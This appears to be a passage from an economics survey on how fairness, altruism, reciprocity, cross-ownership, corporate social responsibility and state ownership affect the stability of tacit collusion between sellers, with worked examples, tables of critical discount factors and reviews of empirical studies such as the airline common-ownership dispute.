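Whether reciprocity helps collusion depends on what sellers regard as fair. *Cournot duopoly and tacit collusion under fairness and reciprocal preferences* (İriş, 2017) models repeated quantity competition and finds that reciprocity helps collusion when sellers have reasonable views of a rival's fair output, but can make it harder when they accept only very low outputs as fair. *Tacit Collusion under Fair Price Perceptions and Reciprocal Preferences* (İriş, 2018) similarly finds, for prices, that reciprocity helps managers collude if they are moderately demanding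 of each other and may hinder them if they are highly demanding.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how a reversal can happen. Suppose that sellers resent even a rival that makes 3 units, with a weight of −0.2, and resent one that makes 4 only slightly more, with a weight of −0.25. A seller then gains 2.6 by adding a unit, partly because it values hurting its rival. Punishment costs it only 2.4 per round, because the sellers already resented each other. The critical discount factor rises to 0.52, slightly above the selfish level.

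*Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion* (2025) gives some support to the idea that collusion needs people willing to retaliate. In its experiment, groups of three sellers received a non-binding price recommendation each round. One algorithm recommended the monopoly price and, after any deviation, three rounds of competitive pricing. This algorithm did not change market prices on average, but it lowered them in groups whose members were not much inclined to punish unfair behavior.

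### When buyers join the comparison

All of these models leave buyers out of the comparison. İriş and Santos-Pinto mention evidence that this omission matters. In a meta-analysis by Christoph Engel, collusion was substantially less common when subjects knew that the buyers were human rather than simulated.

Economic theory offers little guidance on whom people compare themselves with. In their original paper, Fehr and Schmidt call this an empirical question and, for laboratory games, assume that people compare themselves with everyone playing. In a later handbook chapter, Fehr and Schmidt (2006) suggest that a player is likely to matter to those whose payoffs that player can noticeably affect. By that standard, a rival seller clearly belongs in a firm's comparison group, but a single small customer probably does not.

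Being in the comparison group may not help a party much either. The chapter discusses a game in which a proposer divides a sum among three people. The responder can veto the division, which leaves everyone with nothing, and the receiver has no say. Proposers gave the responder a substantial share and the receiver little or nothing, and no responder clearly used the veto on the receiver's behalf. Fehr and Schmidt show that their function predicts this even if all three compare themselves with one another. The proposer has no reason to give the receiver anything unless β is above 2/3, and the responder would lose by vetoing.

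The effect of including buyers in sellers' comparisons depends on how well off the buyers are. Suppose both sellers have α = β = 0.5, the buyers split consumer surplus equally, and each seller compares its profit with its rival's and with each buyer's surplus. The table shows the equilibria in which both sellers produce the same amount. For comparison, each seller earns 16 under selfish competition.

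| Whom each seller compares itself with | Each buyer's surplus under selfish competition | Output of each seller | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival only | not compared | 3 to 4.5 | 3 to 6 |
| The rival and one buyer | 32 | 3.2 to 3.79 | 4.42 to 5.6 |
| The rival and two buyers | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| The rival and twelve buyers | 2.67 | 4.11 to 4.29 | 3.43 to 3.79 |

When sellers compete selfishly, the single buyer gains twice as much as each seller. Sellers who dislike being behind want to reduce the buyer's gain, so every equilibrium price is above the selfish one. Including the buyer in the comparison rules out the low prices that were possible when sellers compared themselves only with each other. Payoffs are equal at the monopoly price, where the buyer and each seller get 18. Total welfare, however, is highest when price equals cost, and then the buyer gets everything and the sellers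 get nothing.

With two buyers, all four parties get 16 under selfish competition, so inequity-averse sellers keep the same price. With twelve buyers, the sellers earn much more than each buyer, so inequity aversion lowers the price and raises total welfare, but only slightly. By contrast, sellers who put half weight on their rival's profit and on consumer surplus would lower the markup to 2.4.

The twelve buyers have the same total demand as the single buyer, so only the way of counting has changed, and it is not obvious which count is right. A seller's profit may go to thousands of shareholders, and a buyer may be a large company or a poor household with no other income. Anyone who gives a seller this preference has to decide whose gains to compare, and that decision can determine whether the price is above or below the selfish level.

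People also disagree about whether equality should take priority over the total payoff. Fehr and Schmidt describe a game in which a person whose own payoff was fixed chose how to divide money between a richer person and a poorer one. Taking 3 units from the richer person gave the poorer one only 1. In a replication with 458 subjects, 56% of economics and business students chose the division with the largest total, and 26% chose the most equal one. Among the other subjects, 28% chose the largest total and 51% chose the most equal division.

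## Repeated competition, punishment and shares held in rivals

When sellers compete repeatedly, concern for rivals makes collusion easier to sustain if it weakens the temptation to undercut more than it weakens the threat of a price war.

### How a price war holds the price up

Suppose the two sellers in the running example share the monopoly output, so that each makes 3 units and earns 18 per round. If either cheats, both switch permanently to the outputs they would choose in a single round. A selfish seller that cheats does best by making 4.5 units, which earns it 20.25 in that round. From the next round on, both make 4 units and earn 16 each. Cheating therefore earns the seller 2.25 more in the first round and 2 less in every later round.

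Let δ be the value of a unit of profit in the next round, relative to a unit now. The later losses are then worth 2δ/(1 − δ) in total, which outweighs the gain of 2.25 if δ is at least 0.529. This is the critical discount factor for quantity competition. (It was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma because a cheat there could add only one unit.) The same reasoning works for any market:

critical discount factor = gain from cheating / (gain from cheating + loss per round of punishment).

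If the sellers post prices for identical goods, one that slightly undercuts the other earns the whole monopoly profit of 36, which is 18 more than it earns by colluding. The price war that follows drives price down to cost, and each seller then earns 18 less per round than under collusion, so the critical discount factor is 0.5. For n selfish sellers, it is 1 − 1/n, the benchmark used by Gilo, Moshe and Spiegel (2006) in *Partial cross ownership and tacit collusion*.

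The threat is credible because, in single-round play, each seller is doing the best it can, given what the other does.

Most firms are patient enough to exceed these thresholds easily. A firm that faces a 5% annual interest rate and sets its price monthly has a δ of about 0.996. But δ is lower if the market might soon disappear, and cheating stays profitable for longer if rivals are slow to notice it. A change in the critical discount factor matters most in markets like these and in markets with many sellers.

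### Altruists as weak enforcers

In *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (1988), Douglas Bernheim and Oded Stark argued that altruism can make cooperation harder. An altruist is less tempted to take advantage of others, but people who treat each other fairly well even without an agreement have less to lose if it breaks down. Povey (2020), in *Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment*, quotes their remark that others may see an altruist as a "softy" and not take the altruist's threats seriously. Stark later added that a group whose altruism grows gradually may become worse off before it is better off.

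Nakao (2008), in *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?*, works out when altruism weakens the threat of punishment more than it weakens the temptation to cheat. Two players repeatedly give each other gifts. A gift of size a is worth a to the recipient and costs the giver c(a). If either gives less than agreed, both go back to the gifts they would make in a single round. Selfish players would then give nothing, while altruists would still give something.

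The result depends on how quickly the cost rises. If c(a) = a², altruism always makes cooperation easier. If c(a) = a⁴, small gifts cost almost nothing, and even mild altruists keep giving them after cooperation breaks down. If the players had agreed on the jointly best gift and put a weight of λ = 0.1 on each other's payoffs, they would keep 60% of the benefit of cooperation after the agreement collapsed. The critical discount factor for that gift rises from 0.25 for selfish players to 0.36 at this weight. It peaks at about 0.37 when λ is near 0.25, then falls toward 0.33 as λ approaches 1. Strong altruists can also sustain somewhat smaller gifts without any threat. Cooperation can therefore be hardest for people who care about each other moderately.

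Nakao cites evidence from lending to groups whose members are responsible for each other's debts. A cooperative lending system that did well in rural Germany in the late nineteenth century failed in Ireland, and one explanation is that neighbors there were too close to one another to penalize a defaulter. A later study in Thailand found that altruism among borrowers was associated with lower repayment. Neither case isolates the effect of the threat of punishment, since close neighbors may also default together for other reasons, such as a bad harvest.

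Bernheim and Stark were concerned about cooperation that society wants. If the cooperating parties are sellers, a weak threat is good news for buyers.

### Two sellers who value each other's profits

Suppose each seller in the running example puts a weight of λ on the other's profit and none on consumer surplus. A round at the monopoly outcome is then worth 18(1 + λ) to each.

If they choose quantities, the best way to cheat is to make (9 − 3λ)/2 units. Counting the harm to the rival, this gains the cheat (9/4)(1 − λ)². In the punishment that follows, each seller makes 12/(3 + λ) units, the single-round output for sellers with these preferences. Compared with the monopoly outcome, each round of punishment costs a seller 18(1 + λ)(1 − λ)²/(3 + λ)². Putting the gain and the loss into the general formula gives

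critical discount factor = (3 + λ)²/(λ² + 14λ + 17).

If the sellers post prices for identical goods, a seller that cheats takes the whole profit of 36 and gains 36 − 18(1 + λ) = 18(1 − λ). As long as λ is below 1, a price war still drives the price down to cost, so each seller loses 18(1 + λ) per round. The critical discount factor is therefore (1 − λ)/2.

For the differentiated products introduced earlier, the same steps give (3 − λ)²/(λ² + 2λ + 17).

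| λ | Prices, identical goods | Prices, differentiated goods | Quantities, identical goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.529 | 0.529 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.431 | 0.514 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.342 | 0.505 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.266 | 0.501 |
| approaching 1 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.500 |

Concern for the rival makes collusion easier in all three markets, but it makes very little difference when sellers choose quantities, because it reduces the loss from punishment almost as much as the gain from cheating. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 cuts the gain from cheating from 2.25 to 0.56, but it also cuts the loss per round of punishment from 2 to 0.55. Punishment is weaker because sellers who care about each other restrain their output even after an agreement fails.

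When sellers of identical goods compete on price, this restraint doesn't survive, and a price war is as fierce as between selfish sellers. Raising λ to 0.5 halves the gain from cheating, from 18 to 9. It also raises the loss per round from 18 to 27, because each seller now counts its own lost profit plus half of its rival's. Bernheim and Stark's argument does not apply here. With differentiated goods, punishment becomes milder but remains costly enough that the weaker temptation to cheat has the larger effect.

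The effect under quantity competition is small partly because there are only two sellers. If n sellers each put a weight of λ on every rival's profit, the critical discount factor is (1 − λ)(n − 1)/n when they compete on price with identical goods. When they compete on quantity, it is (n + k)²/((n + k)² + 4nk), where k = 1 + λ(n − 1).

| Sellers | Prices, λ = 0 | Prices, λ = 0.5 | Quantities, λ = 0 | Quantities, λ = 0.5 |
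|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.52 |

Ten sellers who value each rival's profit half as much as their own can sustain the monopoly price about as easily as two selfish sellers when they compete on quantity, and more easily when they compete on price. Economists usually expect collusion among ten sellers to be fragile.

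Concern for rivals can weaken the threat that supports a cartel, but if the agreement fails, buyers can still pay more than they would after a failed agreement between selfish sellers. In the quantity duopoly, the markup after an agreement fails is 5.14 for sellers with λ = 0.5 and 4 for selfish sellers.

The results change if only one seller cares about its rival. Suppose seller 1 has λ = 0.5, seller 2 is selfish, and they choose quantities. In a single round, seller 1 restricts its output and seller 2 earns 23.04, more than the 18 it would get from an equal share of the monopoly profit. Seller 2 would gain by cheating and would also earn more during the punishment than under the agreement, so no amount of patience would make it keep to the agreement. This happens whenever seller 1's λ is above about 0.17. Seller 1 could still keep the cartel together by letting seller 2 have more than 23.04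 of the joint profit of 36. If the sellers instead set prices for identical goods, one seller's concern has no effect on whether the agreement can last, because both must keep to it and the selfish seller's critical discount factor stays at 0.5.

### Who gains from the punishment

Povey separates the influence of altruism into three effects, using the example of an island where people drink beer in adjacent gardens. Each person who finishes a bottle can walk to the bin or throw the bottle into a neighbor's garden. The islanders can threaten that everyone who finishes a drink later will throw a bottle at the litterer. Altruists are less inclined to litter (the temptation effect), but they are also less willing to throw bottles at a litterer (the willingness effect). The third is the severity effect, which means that altruistic offenders mind a punishment less if it takes something from them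 and gives it to others, as a fine that pays for public services does.

Povey finds that keeping the island free of litter generally requires altruism that is neither too low nor too high. For a cartel, the severity effect depends on whose gains the sellers value, because a price war hurts both sellers and benefits buyers. A seller that cares about its rival but not about buyers counts both sellers' losses, which is why the loss rose from 18 to 27. If the seller also cares about buyers, their benefit offsets part of that harm.

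Suppose both sellers post prices for identical goods and put a weight of 0.25 on both the rival's profit and consumer surplus. A round at the monopoly price is then worth 18 + 4.5 + 4.5 = 27 to each seller. In a price war, price equals cost, so profits are zero and consumer surplus is 72, which makes a round worth 0.25 × 72 = 18. Each seller therefore loses 9 per round of price war, half of what a selfish seller would lose. The critical discount factor, the lowest at which collusion can be sustained, rises from 0.5 to 0.61.

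With a weight of 0.5, a round at the monopoly price and a round of price war are both worth 36, so the threat of a price war is no deterrent and the sellers cannot sustain the monopoly price, however patient they are. If they choose quantities instead, this happens at a weight of only about 0.22. Such sellers might still collude on a lower price. With a weight of 0.5, they would most prefer a common markup of 3, half the monopoly level.

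The same weight of 0.5 on the rival's profit alone makes the monopoly price easier to sustain in every market in the first table. Adding equal concern for buyers makes that price impossible to sustain, whether firms set prices or quantities of identical goods.

Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, study the willingness to punish among people who are both altruistic and reciprocal. Group members choose how much effort, between 0 and 1, to put into a shared project. They can then pay to punish each other. Each member values another's payoff at a + r(2e − 1), where e is the other's effort, a is unconditional altruism and r is the strength of reciprocity. Members punish anyone whose payoff they value negatively, so a member has to contribute at least (r − a)/(2r) to escape punishment.

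More altruism lowers this standard. Suppose r is 0.2 and each unit of effort returns 0.2 to the person who makes it. With no altruism, everyone contributes 0.5, just enough to avoid punishment. When a reaches 0.12, contributions fall to 0.2, the amount selfish people would contribute if nobody could punish them. Further altruism raises contributions, but only to about 0.39 as a approaches 1. Stronger reciprocity widens the range in which altruism reduces contributions.

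Hwang and Bowles cite some behavioral support for their model. In an experiment with American students, a one-standard-deviation increase in altruism reduced spending on punishment by 0.13 standard deviations. But they assume that people punish out of anger, and acknowledge that altruism could increase punishment if people punished to change others' behavior. A firm that matches a rival's price cut is probably trying to keep its customers. The model therefore fits managers who hold grudges better than firms that retaliate for profit.

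### Shares in competitors

A passive stake in a rival gives a firm a share of the rival's profits but no control over it. Gilo and colleagues give several examples of firms that bought such stakes. Microsoft bought about 7% of Apple's nonvoting stock in 1997, and the razor maker Gillette acquired 22.9% of the nonvoting stock of its rival Wilkinson Sword. US courts and antitrust agencies have treated these investments much more leniently than mergers.

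The weight on the rival's profit, λ, depends on the ratio of the controlling owner's stake in the rival to their stake in the firm. An owner with 50% of the firm and 10% of its rival values a dollar of the rival's profit a fifth as much as a dollar of the firm's, so λ = 0.2. If the owner then sells half of the stake in the firm but keeps control, λ doubles to 0.4. Gilo and colleagues therefore argue that authorities should watch both stakes. They point out that Ford reduced its controlling stake in the car rental company Hertz from 55% to 49% shortly after acquiring a passive stake in a competitor, Budget. They also note that managers' pay could have the same effect if it depended on rivals' profits.

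In one example, two firms own 25% of each other and the monopoly profit is 100. Under collusion, each firm's controller receives 50. If one firm undercuts the other, its controller receives 80 and the other controller still receives 20 through the shareholding. The cheating firm's controller therefore gains 30, rather than the 50 they would gain without the shareholdings. This is equivalent to each firm placing a weight of λ = 0.25 on its rival's profit, and it lowers the critical discount factor for collusion from 0.5 to 0.375.

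Gilo and colleagues model any number of identical firms that post prices for identical goods. A larger stake in a rival never makes collusion harder in this model, but it makes collusion easier only under three conditions:

- every firm in the industry holds a stake in at least one rival;
- each of the firms most tempted to cheat, which they call mavericks, has a direct or indirect stake in the firm that is buying shares;
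- the firm whose shares it buys is not itself a maverick.

If any of these conditions fails, the purchase has no effect. A cartel needs every member to hold back, so its stability depends on the member most tempted to cheat. A firm with no stake in any rival is as tempted as before, whatever stakes the others own. This result depends on the firms having equal costs. Gilo, Spiegel and Temurshoev (2012) show that when costs differ, a stake held by the most efficient firm alone can make collusion easier and raise the collusive price.

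In 1992, David Malueg reached a less clear-cut result for two firms that choose quantities and hold equal stakes in each other. The stakes reduce the gain from cheating, but they also soften competition after an agreement breaks down, as in Bernheim and Stark's argument. Pal and Petrakis report in *Asymmetric Passive Cross Ownership and Tacit Collusion* that Malueg found these stakes help collusion whenever the demand curve is straight or concave. Their own formula for a straight demand curve, with each firm holding a share s of the other, matches the one derived above for quantities if λ = s/(1 − s).

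Stakes can hinder collusion when demand is convex, meaning that the price falls steeply at first and then more slowly as output grows. The effect may be small even when demand is extremely convex. For example, if production costs nothing and the price is (1 − Q)¹⁰, where Q is total output, the critical discount factor rises only from 0.462 for selfish sellers to 0.470 at λ = 0.5.

Gilo and colleagues doubt that this case is common, because firms would have no incentive to buy stakes that made collusion harder. Shelegia and Spiegel (2024), in *Horizontal Partial Cross Ownership and Innovation*, make a similar point about Malueg's result. The argument seems right for firms that buy shares to support a cartel, but it is less persuasive for investors who want to spread risk or firms that want to help finance a partner.

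Unequal stakes can also destabilize a cartel. In Pal and Petrakis's model, firms bargain over how to divide the collusive profit. If one firm holds much more of its rival than the rival holds of it, increasing both stakes can raise the critical discount factor. In their numerical example, increasing the stakes from 10% and 42% to 11% and 43% raises it only from 0.51342 to 0.51346. Making the stakes more unequal instead, at 9% and 43%, raises it to 0.5166.

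de Haas and Paha (2021), in *Non-Controlling Minority Shareholdings and Collusion*, identify two more ways in which stakes can hinder collusion. One firm's stake in another can make the other more willing to cheat, because it can expect gentler competition afterwards. The selfish seller above, which earned 23.04 when its agreement with a caring rival broke down, is an extreme case. The other way involves fines. If an authority may catch a cartel, it will fine the rival too, so the dividends a firm expects from its rival fall even if the firm keeps to the agreement. Cheating then sacrifices less.

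### The dispute over airline fares

Large investment funds often own shares in several competing companies, which economists call common ownership. This could make firms concerned for their rivals even if no firm buys another's shares. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu tested this on US airlines in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2014). Airlines suit such a test because they compete route by route, so the same holdings can matter more on one route than another.

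A study of airline routes measured concentration with an index that combines each airline's share of a route with how much of each airline the same investors own and control. On this index, common ownership added ten times the increase in concentration that antitrust authorities presume likely to enhance market power. The study also compared each route with itself over time and found that ticket prices tended to rise when common ownership on the route increased. The relationship remained when the study used only the changes in ownership caused by a merger of two large investors. This is useful evidence because conditions on individual routes are unlikely to have caused the merger.

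Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022), in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, concluded that the index's correlation with fares comes from the airlines' market shares, not from who owns and controls the airlines. Market shares can move together with fares for reasons unrelated to investors, such as a competitor leaving the route. The paper's evidence includes a placebo test designed to keep market shares fixed.

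Azar, Schmalz and Tecu replied in *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'* that the placebo did not do this. Its values had a strong negative correlation with market shares, which they showed happens automatically because the data do not cover every airline on every route in every period. If they are right, the placebo test does not show that ownership is irrelevant. That would not prove that ownership raises fares, which the two sides still dispute.

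Even a firm correlation between common ownership and higher fares would not show why fares are higher. Each airline may compete less aggressively on its own, as in a single round with λ above zero, or common ownership may make collusion easier to sustain. The correlation also would not show how investors' interests reach the managers who set fares, since a fund with a few percent of an airline does not choose its ticket prices. A fund that owns shares across the whole economy also owns shares in companies that buy airline tickets, so its interests include some concern for consumers as well as for rival airlines.

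Shelegia and Spiegel cite a 2024 study by Huse and colleagues of the world's car makers from 2007 to 2021. Investors with holdings in several car makers owned 31% to 39% of the shares in these companies, and other car makers owned 6% to 9%. Although the stakes between car makers were smaller, including them raised the average weight that managers were calculated to place on competitors' profits by 33% to 68%. These weights come from ownership data and a model of how managers respond to owners, so they indicate how strong the incentive to consider competitors' profits could be but don't measure its effect on car prices.

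Shelegia and Spiegel also describe work by Lewellen and Lowry on mergers of financial institutions, which caused large and lasting increases in common ownership. Lewellen and Lowry found no significant effect on firms' profitability or research spending. If common ownership generally made collusion much easier, profits should have risen. Shelegia and Spiegel judge that the evidence on direct stakes between competitors gives some support to the view that such stakes soften competition.

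### Generous people in repeated games

The models treat concern for others as a number that researchers can vary. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, measured it in people and checked whether it predicted cooperation. Their 278 subjects played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas with anonymous partners. After each round, the chance of another round with the same partner was 7/8. To cooperate, a subject paid 2 units to give the partner 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times as much, depending on the session. The computer reversed one choice in eight at random, so a defection might be an accident.

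Afterwards, each subject played a dictator game, dividing $6 with a stranger who had no say in the split. The stranger had not played in the earlier games, so subjects could not use the money to reward or punish a partner. Forty-five percent of subjects gave something, and the average gift was $1.07.

When the benefit of cooperating is 1.5 times the cost, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round, because the threat of losing future cooperation is too weak. In these sessions, subjects who gave money in the dictator game cooperated more often (a coefficient of 0.160, p = 0.045). With larger benefits, self-interest can support cooperation, and giving in the dictator game did not significantly predict it (a coefficient of 0.0415). Subjects in these sessions who gave nothing were, if anything, less likely to defect in every round.

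Subjects' explanations fit this pattern. At every level of benefit, a large majority rated earning the most in the long run as a more important reason to cooperate than helping the partner, doing what was morally right or avoiding upsetting the partner. Inequity aversion also explained the results no better than self-interest. With Fehr and Schmidt's preferred weights, it predicted constant defection at the lowest benefit, where some people cooperated. At higher benefits, it favored a strategy that few people used.

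The finding about generosity is not very secure. Only 72 subjects, in three sessions, played with the lowest benefit. The result for this group was weaker when the researchers measured generosity by the amount given instead of by whether a subject gave anything (p = 0.086). The difference between the lowest benefit and the others was statistically significant only after they controlled for individual characteristics such as age and gender.

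Still, the pattern is what one would expect from the critical discount factors. If sellers are already patient enough to collude out of self-interest, lowering the threshold for collusion further changes little. Concern for rivals should matter more where selfish sellers could not sustain a high price because they rarely meet, cannot see each other's prices or are too numerous. Unlike colluding sellers, however, Dreber and colleagues' subjects harmed nobody by cooperating, so a generous subject had no reason not to cooperate.

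## State-owned and socially responsible firms that count consumers

Some sellers have reasons to care about buyers but not about rivals. A state-owned company may have a mandate to serve the public, and many private companies say they have a responsibility to society. In a single round of competition, concern for buyers lowers prices. But it may not prevent collusion, because sellers who care about buyers may still gain by coordinating.

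### What two consumer-minded sellers would agree on

Suppose both sellers in the running example put a weight of θ = 0.25 on consumer surplus and none on each other's profit. If they compete, each makes 4.8 units, so total output is 9.6 and the markup is 2.4. If they instead agree on the output that maximizes the sum of their objectives, they maximize their joint profit plus half of consumer surplus, because each of them counts a quarter of it. For any θ below 1, the sum is

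Q(12 − Q) + 2θ × Q²/2, which is highest at Q = 6/(1 − θ).

With θ = 0.25, the sellers agree on 8 units, the same amount selfish sellers produce when they compete. Colluding raises each seller's profit from 11.52 to 16 and lowers consumer surplus from 46.08 to 32, which leaves buyers no worse off than under selfish competition.

With θ = 0.5, the two sellers produce 12 units in total whether they compete or collude. If one seller raises its output slightly, the price falls, and the other loses profit on its 6 units while buyers gain on all 12. The other seller gives the buyers' gain half weight, so the two effects cancel and it has no reason to want its rival to produce less. With n sellers, the effects cancel at θ = 1/n.

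| θ | Total output if they compete in quantities | Best joint output | Markup under the agreement | Critical discount factor, quantities | Critical discount factor, prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0.529 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 8.57 | 6.67 | 5.33 | 0.534 | 0.581 |
| 0.25 | 9.6 | 8 | 4 | 0.543 | 0.727 |
| 0.4 | 10.91 | 10 | 2 | 0.558 | 0.893 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 12 | 0 | nothing to agree on | nothing to agree on |

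The last two columns give the patience that sellers of identical goods need to keep to their own best agreement when the punishment is a permanent return to competition. For sellers who choose quantities, concern for buyers barely changes the patience required. As θ rises from 0 to 0.4, both the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment shrink, and the loss shrinks only slightly faster. Buyers benefit mainly because the sellers want a lower price, and much less because the agreement is harder to sustain.

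Fragility matters more when sellers set prices, because concern for buyers makes a price war a much weaker threat. With θ = 0.25, undercutting raises a seller's payoff by 16, and each round of a price war lowers it by only 6.

### Models of corporate social responsibility

Economists have used this objective to model corporate social responsibility (CSR), which the European Commission defines as companies' responsibility for their impact on society. Mota (2020), in *Essays on Collusion*, studies two private firms that choose quantities to maximize profit plus a share of consumer surplus. Each firm's marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, rises with its output. When both firms give consumer surplus the same weight, their concern for consumers makes collusion harder, but the effect is again small. For identical goods, the critical discount factor in Mota's formula rises from 0.516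 when firms maximize only profit to 0.545 when the weight is 0.5.

*Corporate Social Responsibility and Firms Ability to Collude* (Lambertini and Tampieri, 2011) also finds that giving weight to consumer surplus favors competition. This holds under both full and partial collusion, whether firms punish cheating by returning to competition forever or by using the most effective punishment available. Production in the model causes pollution, and a stronger link between the two is anticompetitive under partial collusion. Responsibility to the environment and responsibility to customers can therefore have opposite effects on prices.

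In Mota's model, collusion can even raise output. For identical goods, this happens when the weight on consumer surplus is above 0.5. Each firm would then like the other to produce more, because it values the buyers' gain more than its own lost profit, and an agreement lets both expand. Mota considers only weights at which the firms don't lose money, which for identical goods means a weight of at most 0.625. (With constant unit costs, as in the running example, any weight above 0.5 leads to losses.)

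Mota concludes that collusion between socially responsible firms can improve welfare, but measures welfare by consumer surplus alone. Judged by total welfare, the extra output is wasteful. At a weight of 0.5, the price already equals marginal cost, so any further units cost more to make than buyers are willing to pay. The case for tolerating such a cartel is therefore weak, even if an authority could verify how much its members cared about consumers.

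It is also uncertain how many firms fit the model. Mota cites a 2017 KPMG survey in which more than three quarters of the world's 250 largest companies included some non-financial information in their annual reports. Publishing such information doesn't show that a company gives up profit to lower its prices.

### Profitable concern for buyers

A firm may commit to valuing consumers because doing so raises its profit. Suppose the owner of seller 1 wants only profit but can instruct its manager to put weight on consumer surplus. Seller 2 is selfish and knows about the instruction. The most profitable weight for seller 1 is θ = 1/3, which leads to the same outcome as the half weight on everyone's gains considered earlier. Seller 2 produces less, so seller 1 earns 18 instead of 16, and seller 2 earns only 9.

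If both owners can do this, each has a reason to. They settle on weights of about 0.22, and each firm makes 4.68 units and earns only 12.3. The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma, because both would earn more if they agreed to drop the instruction to their managers. Buyers benefit because the markup falls to 2.63.

Gomez Martinez (2024), in *Can Collaboration Promote Corporate Social Responsibility?*, describes a similar worry that companies allowed to cooperate on CSR may collude to do less of it. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines set conditions for exempting sustainability agreements from the ban on cartels, mainly that the improvements must be large enough and benefit consumers too.

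The strategic advantage depends on rivals competing less aggressively in response. When sellers set the prices of differentiated products, a rival responds to a lower price by cutting its own, so an owner who wants only profit has no reason to give this instruction.

Concern for consumers can also keep competitors out. Mota mentions that social or environmental investments could do this by raising rivals' costs. The objective itself can have the same effect. Suppose seller 1 is the only seller, and a selfish seller 2 could enter at a cost of 10 per round. Against a selfish incumbent, seller 2 would earn 16 before that cost, so it would enter and the markup would be 4. Against an incumbent with θ = 1/3, it would earn only 9, so it would stay out.

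The incumbent then makes 7.2 units and earns 34.56, more than twice what it would earn if it were selfish and had to share the market. Its markup of 4.8 is lower than a selfish monopolist's, but higher than the markup if the incumbent were selfish and seller 2 had entered. The incumbent's sincere concern for its customers therefore leaves them worse off, because it discourages a competitor. Total welfare is still higher than with entry, 60.5 compared with 54, because nobody pays the entry cost.

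### A public firm outside the cartel

Economists often assume that state-owned firms, unlike the firms above, maximize total welfare, which includes their rivals' profits. They call a market where such firms compete with private ones a mixed oligopoly. *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises* (Poyago-Theotoky, 2024) reviews the theory and treats the difference in objectives as the defining feature of these markets.

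With constant unit costs and enough capacity, a single welfare-maximizing firm supplies the whole market at cost, leaving private firms no sales to collude over. Most models of mixed oligopoly avoid this result by assuming that marginal cost rises. In the running example, suppose each firm's marginal cost starts at c and rises by 1 with each unit produced. A public firm that supplied all 12 units would spend almost c + 12 on the last one and sell it for c. It instead produces until the price equals its marginal cost, which would happen at 6 units if it were alone in the market. Private firms can make additional units more cheaply, so they can sell at a profit.

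Correia-da-Silva and Pinho (2018), in *Collusion in mixed oligopolies and the coordinated effects of privatization*, study collusion among private firms that compete with public ones. They find that public firms make this collusion harder to sustain and may make it unprofitable. A market with three private firms and a fourth that is either public or private shows how this can happen. All four firms choose quantities, and each correctly anticipates the others' output.

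| The fourth firm | What the firms do | Price above c | Profit of each of the three private firms | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | All four compete | 3.43 | 4.41 | 36.7 | 55.8 |
| Public | The three private firms collude | 4.36 | 4.17 | 29.2 | 51.2 |
| Private | All four compete | 4.00 | 6.00 | 32.0 | 56.0 |
| Private | Three collude and the fourth stays out | 5.33 | 6.22 | 22.2 | 51.6 |
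| Private | All four collude | 6.67 | 8.00 | 14.2 | 46.2 |

The three private firms would lose by colluding against a public firm. When they cut output, the public firm raises its own from 3.43 to 4.36 units, which reverses part of the price increase. If the fourth firm instead cared only about its own profit, it would also expand, but by less, so the cartel would gain a little.

The table also illustrates Correia-da-Silva and Pinho's argument about privatization. Economists had found that privatizing the public firm benefits society when there are many firms, because it spreads output more evenly among them and so lowers production costs. With four competing firms, privatization raises total welfare slightly, from 55.8 to 56. But if all four collude after privatization, total welfare falls to 46.2. Correia-da-Silva and Pinho conclude that privatization makes collusion easier and is harmful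 whenever the firms manage to collude afterwards, which they always can if they are patient enough.

In *Mixed oligopolies and collusion* (2016), Stefano Colombo appears to reach the opposite conclusion. He considers a cartel of some of the private firms, with a partly state-owned firm outside it, and finds that increasing the government's share may help the cartel. According to Mota, this is because the partly state-owned firm tends to produce more as the government's share rises, which makes the punishment for cheating harsher.

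The two papers disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Colombo changes the ownership of a firm that stays outside the cartel throughout, whereas in Correia-da-Silva and Pinho's analysis, privatization turns a firm that would resist a cartel into one that could profit from joining. This difference does not explain all of the disagreement, because in the four-firm market a public outsider is still worse for the cartel than a private one.

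The result also depends on how the outsider reacts when the cartel raises its price. Suppose three firms with constant unit costs set prices for differentiated products. Each firm's sales equal 12 minus twice its own markup plus half the sum of the other two markups. Two firms form a cartel and the third stays out.

The cartel members' critical discount factor is 0.39 if the outsider is selfish and 0.31 if it is a public firm that maximizes total welfare, so collusion is easier to sustain with the public firm. When the cartel members raise their markups, a selfish outsider raises its own by a quarter as much. The public firm raises its own by half as much, because a price far below the others would draw buyers away from products they value more relative to production cost. Its price therefore rises more than a selfish outsider's would when the cartel holds and falls more in a price war, and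 both make cheating less attractive.

Buyers may still prefer the public outsider. The cartel members' markup is 4.36 with a public outsider and 4.70 with a selfish one, and the outsider's own markup is 2.18 instead of 4.17. But if the cartel exists only because of the extra stability, buyers of the two cartel products would pay less with a selfish outsider, because there would be no cartel and all three markups would be 4.

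### When the public firm joins the agreement

State-owned firms have also been members of cartels. Mota, Correia-da-Silva and Pinho (2020), in *Welfare-Improving Mixed Collusion*, list cases from several countries:

- In 1997, Spain's competition authority fined a dairy cartel led by a state-owned firm. Mota adds that this firm was the largest of 49 producers in the cartel and bought 17% of the milk.
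- In 2010, the European Commission fined 11 air cargo carriers, three of them partly state-owned, for fixing prices.
- In 2015, France fined 20 logistics firms for price fixing. The largest fine went to Geodis, which belongs to the state railway SNCF.
- In 2019, Portugal fined 14 banks, the biggest of them state-owned, a total of €225 million for exchanging commercial data.

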